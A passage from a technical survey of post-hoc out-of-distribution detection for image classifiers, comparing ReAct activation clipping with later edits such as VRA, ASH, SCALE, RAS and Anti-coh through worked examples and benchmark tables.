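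Clipping can make almost no difference on small images when the network is stronger. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 and scored images by energy. The FPR95 was 12.40% without clipping and 12.33% with it, compared with 31.72% for the unclipped DenseNet. On CIFAR-100, clipping changed the transformer's FPR95 by only 0.3 points.

### Images chosen or altered to mislead the classifier

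Clipping fails on some unfamiliar images even with the ResNet-50 for which Sun and colleagues designed it. Zhao and colleagues added several test sets to the original four. Clipping lowered FPR95 from 18.2% to 5.1% on handwritten digits and from 82.4% to 68.6% on Species, a collection of photographs of living things. On ImageNet-O, clipping lowered FPR95 only from 100% to 98.1% and raised AUROC from 41.9% to 52.4%, about the level of guessing.

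ImageNet-O is an unusually hard test for this network. Its images were selected because a ResNet-50 confidently assigned them to known classes, so they don't represent what a camera would normally record. Still, the dataset shows that confident mistakes can remain after clipping, presumably because many moderately strong activations can together support the wrong class.

Unlike out-of-distribution images, deliberately altered images still show familiar classes, but someone has changed them to make the classifier fail. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 post-hoc detectors, including ReAct, on such images. They rated only two as even partly robust, and ReAct was not one of them. Their tests targeted only the classifier, so an attack that also targeted the detector would be a harder test. ReAct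 therefore can't replace security measures where people have a reason to mislead the system.

### Checks before using clipping

A developer can find out whether clipping suits a particular network in an afternoon, since none of these checks requires training:

1. Record the activations that feed the final linear layer for about 1,000 ID images, and count how many are zero or negative. If most are zero, a cap at the 90th percentile may clip a large share of the rest, so 95 or 99 is a safer start. If many are negative, the cap leaves half of the problem untouched.
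2. Apply the threshold to fresh ID images. With p = 90, about 10% of the activations should exceed c. A very different share suggests a mistake, such as computing c before pooling and clipping after it.
3. Measure MSP, the largest logit and the energy score without clipping. The clipped detector should beat the best of the three. Beating the unclipped energy score is too easy on many transformers.
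4. For each image, add up the amounts by which activations exceed c. Compare the average for ID images with the average for a sample of unfamiliar ones. If ID images lose more, as in the CIFAR-10 example, clipping is unlikely to help much. This ignores the weights of the final layer, so the detection results should decide.
5. Test on several kinds of unfamiliar images that played no part in choosing c, including near-OOD images, on which gains are usually small. Look at each set separately, because an average can hide a loss like the one on house numbers. Use both AUROC and the definition of FPR95 that matches how the system will set λ.
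6. Include inputs that a person would reject at once, such as blank frames, noise and simulated sensor faults. Krumpl and colleagues used synthetic images of this kind, and found that results varied more between networks and detectors on them than on near-OOD images. The unclipped energy score on MLP-Mixer-B accepted 99.6% of handwritten digits, and clipping only reduced that to 94.7%.
7. Repeat the tests after any retraining, even if the architecture stays the same, and estimate c again from the new network's activations. For small networks trained in-house, test two or three training runs, since a gain on one of them may be chance.

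## Do later methods show a better way to edit activations?

On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, several later edits detect OOD images better than clipping. Much of their lead on the original four test sets comes from Textures, where clipping was weakest. On networks whose activations can be negative, some of these edits do worse than no edit.

### The same five activations under each method

Suppose an image has penultimate activations of 3.2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. ReAct with c = 1 changes only the first. The table shows the result of each edit, with the settings explained below it.

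| Method | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| ReAct | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| VRA | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| VRA+ | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| BFAct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| ASH-S | 11.17 | 2.79 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCALE | 11.17 | 2.79 | 2.09 | 1.05 | 0.35 |
| Optimised shaping | 1.07 | 1.33 | 1.00 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
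| RAS | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

**VRA** adds a lower threshold a to ReAct's cap:

$$g(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & z < a \\ z & a \le z \le c \\ c & z > c \end{cases}$$

The example uses a = 0.5 and c = 1. VRA+ also adds a constant γ, here 0.3, to the activations between the thresholds, because the optimal edit that Xu and colleagues derived raises moderate activations. This can reverse the order of two units. In the example, the activation of 0.8 becomes 1.1, while the activation of 3.2 is clipped to 1.

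**BFAct**, by Kong and Li, replaces the sharp cap with a smooth curve borrowed from the Butterworth filter in electronics:

$$g(z) = \frac{z}{\sqrt{1 + (z/t)^{2N}}}$$

With N = 1, the curve levels off at t, like a soft cap. Zhao and colleagues tested it with N = 2 and t at the 95th percentile. At that setting, the output peaks at about 0.71t when z equals t, then falls roughly as t²/z instead of leveling off. With t = 1.5, an activation of 3.2 becomes 0.69, while an activation of 0.8 becomes 0.77.

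**ASH**, by Djurisic and colleagues, works from each image's own activations and needs no ID data. It sets the lowest p% of them to zero. The simplest version, ASH-P, stops there, and ASH-B gives all the survivors one common value. ASH-S multiplies the survivors by exp(r), where

$$r = \frac{Q}{Q_p}$$

Q is the sum of all the activations and Q_p is the sum of the ones ASH-S keeps. If it keeps only the two largest activations in the example, Q is 5, Q_p is 4 and r is 1.25, so it multiplies both activations by about 3.49. On a ResNet-50 with p = 90, it keeps about 205 of the 2,048 activations.

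**SCALE** comes from Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*. It computes the same factor as ASH-S but applies it to every activation and removes none:

$$\bar{h}(x) = e^{r}\, h(x)$$

**Optimised feature shaping** multiplies each activation by a number that depends on the interval it falls in. Zhao and colleagues first found the best multipliers using OOD images, which a developer doesn't have. Their practical version leaves out the OOD term. If I_k is the average contribution of interval k to the top logit on ID images, the multiplier is

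$$\theta_k = \sqrt{K}\,\frac{I_k}{\lVert I \rVert}$$

where K is the number of intervals and ‖I‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared contributions. The real method uses 100 intervals of equal width. For the example, suppose there are only four, divided at 0.5, 1 and 2, with contributions of −1, 5, 3 and 1. Then ‖I‖ is 6 and the multipliers are −1/3, 5/3, 1 and 1/3.

The negative multiplier for small activations has a plausible basis. Zhao and colleagues found that activations below 0.5 in the ResNet-50 are often multiplied by negative weights for the predicted class, and that these weights are more negative on ID images than on OOD images. Reversing the sign of these activations therefore raises the top logit more for ID images.

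Leaving out the OOD term is harmless if OOD contributions are roughly proportional to the ID ones, but smaller. This held well on seven of the eight test sets, where the ID-only multipliers came within 0.4 points of the AUROC of multipliers fitted to the OOD images themselves. On ImageNet-O, whose images were selected for causing confident mistakes, the ID-only multipliers reached an AUROC of 59.3%, compared with 70.2% for those fitted to the OOD images.

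**RAS**, by Guglielmo and Masana, replaces the j-th largest activation with μ_j, the average j-th largest activation on ID images. The example assumes averages of 2.0, 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. After the edit, every image has the same set of activation values, assigned to units according to their original rank. The score therefore depends on the order of the original activations but not on their size.

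The ResNet-50 labelled 76.04% of ImageNet images correctly after the edit, compared with 76.17% before, so the order of the units evidently carries nearly all the information the classifier needs. RAS has no threshold to tune, and it needs only a few ID images to estimate the averages well enough to improve on the energy score.

### Results on the original ImageNet test sets

The next table gives FPR95 for a ResNet-50 on the four test sets from the ReAct paper. All results use the energy score and treat ID images as the positive class. The BFAct and optimised shaping results are from Zhao and colleagues, the VRA results from Xu and colleagues, and the ASH-S and SCALE results from Xu, Chen and colleagues.

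| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 55.72 | 59.26 | 64.92 | 53.72 | 58.41 |
| ReAct | 20.38 | 24.20 | 33.85 | 47.30 | 31.43 |
| BFAct | 20.53 | 20.94 | 30.17 | 54.01 | 31.41 |
| Optimised shaping | 15.90 | 34.00 | 43.61 | 21.61 | 28.78 |
| VRA | 15.70 | 26.94 | 37.85 | 21.47 | 25.49 |
| VRA+ | 15.48 | 23.50 | 34.62 | 19.66 | 23.31 |
| ASH-S | 11.49 | 27.98 | 39.78 | 11.93 | 22.80 |
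| SCALE | 9.50 | 23.27 | 34.51 | 12.93 | 20.05 |

SCALE has the lowest average, 11.4 points below ReAct. Its lead totals 46 points across the four sets, but 34 of those come from Textures. Without Textures, ReAct averages 26.1%, slightly better than ASH-S (26.4%) and VRA (26.8%) and clearly better than optimised shaping (31.2%). SCALE's average is still lower, at 22.4%, but most of that difference comes from the plant photographs. On Places, BFAct is the only edit in the table that beats ReAct.

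BFAct's average is almost identical to ReAct's, but the two come from different experiments. In Zhao and colleagues' runs, ReAct averaged 30.7%, so BFAct was slightly worse. It did about 3 points better on each of the two scene sets and 8 points worse on Textures. So lowering the largest activations further than a cap does isn't a general improvement.

VRA gives the cleanest test of removing small activations. Zhao and colleagues list the same VRA results with a lower threshold of 0.5 and an upper threshold of 1.0, which is the threshold ReAct uses on this network. VRA therefore differs from ReAct here only in setting activations below 0.5 to zero, which affects about 65% of ID activations. This lowered FPR95 by 25.8 points on Textures and 4.7 on iNaturalist, but raised it by 2.7 on SUN and 4.0 on Places.

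The later methods also beat clipping on the DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, where ReAct had hardly helped. The average FPR95 was 26.45% with ReAct, 15.85% with VRA+, 15.05% with ASH-S and 12.57% with SCALE.

That success depends on the network. Xu, Chen and colleagues found that SCALE raised AUROC from 94.0% to 98.7% for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images of house numbers. Kim and colleagues found that it lowered AUROC from 91.0% to 84.9% for OpenOOD's ResNet-18 on the same test set.

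### The dispute over pruning and scaling

Xu, Chen and colleagues argue that ASH works because of its scaling and despite its pruning. They reason that if the largest activations make up a smaller share of an image's total activation (Q_p/Q) on ID images than on OOD images, pruning removes proportionally more from the ID images and brings their scores closer to those of OOD images. Scaling by exp(r) moves the scores further apart, because a smaller share means a larger r.

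For example, an ID image might have activations of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and an OOD image might have 1.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Keeping only the two largest activations would remove 42% of the ID total and 10% of the OOD total. SCALE would instead multiply the ID activations by 5.7 and the OOD activations by 3.0.

Scaling and clipping can therefore both exploit the concentration of OOD activation in a few units. Clipping reduces activations that are large in absolute terms. SCALE's scaling factor depends on how uneven the activations are within one image, so doubling every activation leaves it unchanged.

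To derive the pattern, Xu, Chen and colleagues assume that activations follow a rectified Gaussian distribution in both groups. They prove, using some approximations, that the share is smaller on ID images for a range of percentiles if

$$\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}}{\sigma_{\text{in}}} > \frac{\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sigma_{\text{out}}}$$

where μ and σ are the centre and spread before the ReLU. Their check of the Gaussian assumption is weak. They tested each image's activations for normality and took average p-values above 0.05 as support. If the assumption were true, the p-values would average about 0.5, but the averages ranged from 0.08 on iNaturalist to 0.30 on ImageNet.

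Guglielmo and Masana measured the two ratios and found that the condition fails in three of OpenOOD's four standard setups. In those three, the share was larger on ID images for most percentiles, so by the same reasoning pruning should help and scaling should harm. The first four rows below show their detection results, one row per setup. The table gives average AUROC on OpenOOD's test sets. For methods that use a threshold, the thresholds were tuned on held-out OOD images.

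| ID dataset and network | No edit | ReAct | ASH-P | ASH-S | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.00 | 89.31 | 89.47 | 82.90 | 85.18 | 90.24 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.15 | 80.52 | 80.34 | 81.52 | 81.29 | 82.09 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.51 | 88.13 | 88.02 | 90.51 | 90.29 | 89.51 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.03 | 87.15 | 85.44 | 89.68 | 90.42 | 86.55 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 76.76 | 84.27 | 63.24 | 56.18 | 59.05 | 83.78 |
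| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | 69.36 | 77.87 | 31.68 | 32.59 | 60.10 | 83.31 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 59.36 | 80.85 | 16.89 | 26.86 | 65.22 | 84.86 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 72.35 | 79.12 | 22.32 | 22.68 | 68.64 | 81.48 |

These results don't fit the theory well. SCALE improved on the plain energy score in three of the four standard setups. The condition also fails in three of the four, so SCALE must have helped in at least two where the theory predicts harm. The condition therefore isn't necessary for scaling to work. This may be because the condition describes typical activations in each group, while the ranking depends on individual images and on the weights of the final layer.

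Pruning alone isn't always harmful either. Moderate pruning can help even on the ImageNet ResNet-50, the network that best fits the argument against it. Xu, Chen and colleagues found that AUROC fell steadily as they pruned more activations from this network. But in Guglielmo and Masana's tests, ASH-P, which only prunes, raised its AUROC by 1.4 points. Zhao and colleagues found that pruning with p = 60 lowered its average FPR95 over eight test sets from 61.0% to 55.3%.

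The narrower claim, that ASH-S improves when it stops pruning, holds on ImageNet, where SCALE's AUROC was 1.7 points higher than ASH-S's on near-OOD images but only 0.06 points higher on far-OOD images. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, ASH-S was ahead by 0.2 points.

Scaling the activations also changes the energy score in a way unrelated to differences between images. If activations can't be negative, r is at least 1, so SCALE multiplies every activation by at least 2.7. As the logits grow, the top logit accounts for more of the score. Kim and colleagues found that on the ResNet-50, its average share rose from 92.3% to 99.9% on OOD images and from 97.6% to essentially 100% on ID images.

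This effect matters little on the ResNet-50, where the largest logit alone is only 0.3 AUROC points better than the energy score. It matters much more on ConvNeXt-B, where Kim and colleagues measured an AUROC of 57.6% for the energy score, 64.3% for SCALE and 73.8% for the largest logit with no edit. Switching from the energy score to the largest logit therefore raised AUROC more than SCALE did.

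### What the bias term does to the predicted class

Xu, Chen and colleagues also argue that SCALE preserves accuracy, because multiplying all activations by the same positive number leaves the logits in the same order. This overlooks the constants in the final layer. The new logit is

$$\bar{f}_k(x) = e^{r}\, w_k \cdot h(x) + b_k$$

and the factor multiplies only the first term. Suppose the weighted sums are 1.0 for class A and 0.9 for class B, and the constants are 0 and 0.2. The original logits are 1.0 and 1.1, so the network predicts B. With a factor of 3.49, they become 3.49 and 3.34, and the prediction changes to A.

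With a factor above 1, the prediction can change only if the original top class led because of a larger constant. This is probably uncommon, since the paper lists the ResNet-50's accuracy as 76.18% both with and without scaling, but that is an empirical result, not a guarantee. Kim and colleagues are more careful, claiming that scaling leaves the prediction unchanged when the constants are zero.

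Multiplying the constants by the same factor would make the guarantee exact. Another remedy is to take the label from the original activations, as Sun and colleagues suggest for ReAct. The accuracy advantage that the SCALE paper reports over ReAct (75.58%) and ASH-S (75.51%) therefore applies only when a system takes its labels from the edited activations.

### Scaling when activations can be negative

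SCALE's factor also depends on activations never being negative. Take activations of 3, 1, −1 and −2.5, and let Q_p be the sum of the two largest. Q, the sum of all four, is 0.5 and Q_p is 4, so r is 0.125 and the factor is 1.13. If the last activation were −3.5, Q would be −0.5 and the factor would be 0.88. SCALE would then shrink the activations even though the response is more extreme, because positive and negative values cancel in Q.

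In Guglielmo and Masana's tests, SCALE did worse than the plain energy score on three of the four ImageNet networks other than ResNet-50. ASH-S did even worse, with an AUROC of 22.7% on ViT-B/16, which means it usually scored OOD images above ID images. ASH-P has no scaling factor but failed in the same way. Pruning by value discards every strongly negative activation, including those that count as evidence for a class because they are multiplied by negative weights.

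RAS avoids the problem because it only needs to sort the activations. It beat ReAct by 2 to 5 AUROC points on the two ConvNeXts and ViT-B/16. In FPR95, it beat all the other edits in every setting except the ResNet-50. Guglielmo and Masana report this as the only exception overall, but in AUROC RAS also lost to ReAct on EfficientNet-B0 and to both ASH-S and SCALE on ImageNet-200.

### What a cap assumes about OOD images

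The information-theoretic account by Mondal and colleagues also offers a way to compare the edits, by asking which assumptions about OOD data would make each shape the best choice. If Z is one unit's activation, Z̃ its edited value, and Y a label that states whether the image is ID or OOD, the best edit minimises

$$-\big[D(\tilde p_{\text{in}}\,\|\,\tilde p_{\text{out}}) + D(\tilde p_{\text{out}}\,\|\,\tilde p_{\text{in}})\big] + \alpha\big[I(Z;\tilde Z) - \beta\, I(\tilde Z;Y)\big]$$

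D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and I is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The weight α sets the strength of the penalty on retained detail, and β sets how much the objective reduces that penalty for detail that helps to tell ID from OOD.

The account allows random edits, which can turn the same activation into different values, and compares existing methods with the average of the best random edit. If the OOD distribution is normal, that average resembles ReAct when α is large and optimised feature shaping when α is small. If the distribution is Laplace or a version of the inverse Gaussian, the average also removes small activations, as VRA and ASH do. Noisier OOD data need a larger α, so clipping suits data where preserving small differences between large activations does more harm than good.

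This helps explain why no edit works best on every test set. Removing small activations helped on Textures and hurt on SUN and Places, so if the account is right, activations on Textures have heavier tails. But a similar shape doesn't show that a method works for the reason given. The calculation also treats each unit separately, so it can explain the pruning in ASH but not the scaling factor that ASH-S and SCALE compute from the whole vector.

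Mondal and colleagues used the account to build a detector called PLF, which replaces the fixed shapes with three straight segments. The first segment covers small activations, and the curve can jump where the second begins. ReAct and VRA are both special cases of this curve. In the 2026 version, PLF was the only one of 21 methods to rank in the top three on every combination of dataset and network they tested.

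An automated search chooses PLF's seven parameters by maximising AUROC on a sample of ID and OOD images. PLF's flexibility means that an unrepresentative sample could harm its performance more than ReAct's.

### Newer methods in 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods keep SCALE's factor but change how they compute or apply it. LTS (2025), by Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic, multiplies the logits themselves, including the constants, so a positive factor cannot change the predicted class. It sets negative activations to zero before computing the factor. Kim and colleagues argue that this discards useful information, and use absolute values instead:

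$$r_{\text{abs}} = \frac{\sum_i |h_i|}{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top}} |h_i|}$$

Here "top" means the units with the largest absolute activations. For activations of 3, 1, −1 and −2.5, the top two are 3 and −2.5, so r_abs is 7.5/5.5, or 1.36. On ViT-B/16, using r_abs raised SCALE's average AUROC from 68.3% to 81.6%. Setting negative activations to zero instead gave 78.7%. On EfficientNet-B1, using r_abs raised AUROC from 50.8% to 80.9%.

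Their full method, Anti-coh, then subtracts a penalty. It splits the top logit into contributions that raise it, with total C₊, and contributions that lower it, with total size C₋:

$$r_{\text{anti}} = r_{\text{abs}} - \kappa\,\frac{C_-}{C_+ + C_-}$$

If contributions of +6 and −2 make up the top logit, the fraction is 0.25. The fraction tends to be higher on OOD images, so their factor falls more. Anti-coh had an average AUROC of 85.8% over ten ImageNet networks, the highest of the 13 methods compared. It needs no training images, but the constant κ and the percentile need tuning.

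ActSub (Zöngür and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard matrix factorisation of the final layer's weights to split each activation vector into two parts, one along the directions that affect the logits most and the other along those that affect them least. It applies an edit such as SCALE to the first part and computes an energy score. It then measures how closely the second part's direction matches those of the most similar images in a 10% sample of the training set. Finally, it raises one of the two scores to a tuned power and multiplies it by the other.

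On the original four ImageNet sets, ActSub had an average FPR95 of 15.14%, about 5 points lower than SCALE alone. Most of that gain depends on using both parts of the activations. The edited part alone averaged 21.82% and did badly on Textures (43.48%). The other part, which is compared with training images, averaged 44.32% alone but had only 8.53% on Textures. This comparison seems to supply information about textures that editing the activations doesn't.

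Catalyst and DAVIS, both from 2026 and by the same researchers, use information from one step earlier in the network. A ResNet averages each unit's responses over all positions in the image, which hides whether a response was strong in one place or moderate everywhere. Catalyst uses the mean, spread and maximum of those responses to compute a scaling factor, and DAVIS adds such statistics to the activations. Neither works directly on a standard vision transformer, which has no such averaging step.

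### Where clipping remains competitive

Clipping compares best with ASH and SCALE on networks with negative activations. Kim and colleagues tested seven such networks, and ReAct had a higher AUROC than SCALE on six. Averaged over all ten of their networks, including three without negative activations, the results were:

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 80.97 | 65.47 |
| ReAct | 82.05 | 65.67 |
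| VRA | 67.83 | 75.04 |
| ASH-S | 47.85 | 81.34 |
| SCALE | 71.28 | 70.39 |
| LTS | 80.78 | 58.45 |
| Optimised shaping | 84.74 | 58.12 |
| Anti-coh | 85.81 | 52.76 |

ReAct was more reliable than VRA, ASH-S and SCALE, mainly because it harms detection less when its assumptions fail, but it was no better than plain MSP in FPR95. Optimised shaping did worse than VRA on the original four sets but scored 17 AUROC points higher across these networks, so ranking the methods on ResNet-50 alone would have favoured the wrong one.

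VRA adds a lower threshold to ReAct, and its poor result on ViT-B/16 shows that this small change can make the method transfer less well to other models. VRA's AUROC was 41.4% and ReAct's was 78.7%, even though both methods were tuned. If the lower threshold is positive, VRA sets every negative activation to zero, whereas ReAct leaves them unchanged.

Clipping can also work well inside a newer method when the OOD images differ clearly from the training classes. On OpenOOD's far-OOD sets, ActSub with clipping reached an AUROC of 96.56%, close to both ActSub with SCALE (96.96%) and SCALE alone (96.53%). On near-OOD images, it reached 77.70%, compared with 84.24% for ActSub with SCALE. A developer who mainly expects near-OOD images therefore has a stronger reason to replace clipping, provided the network's activations can't be negative.
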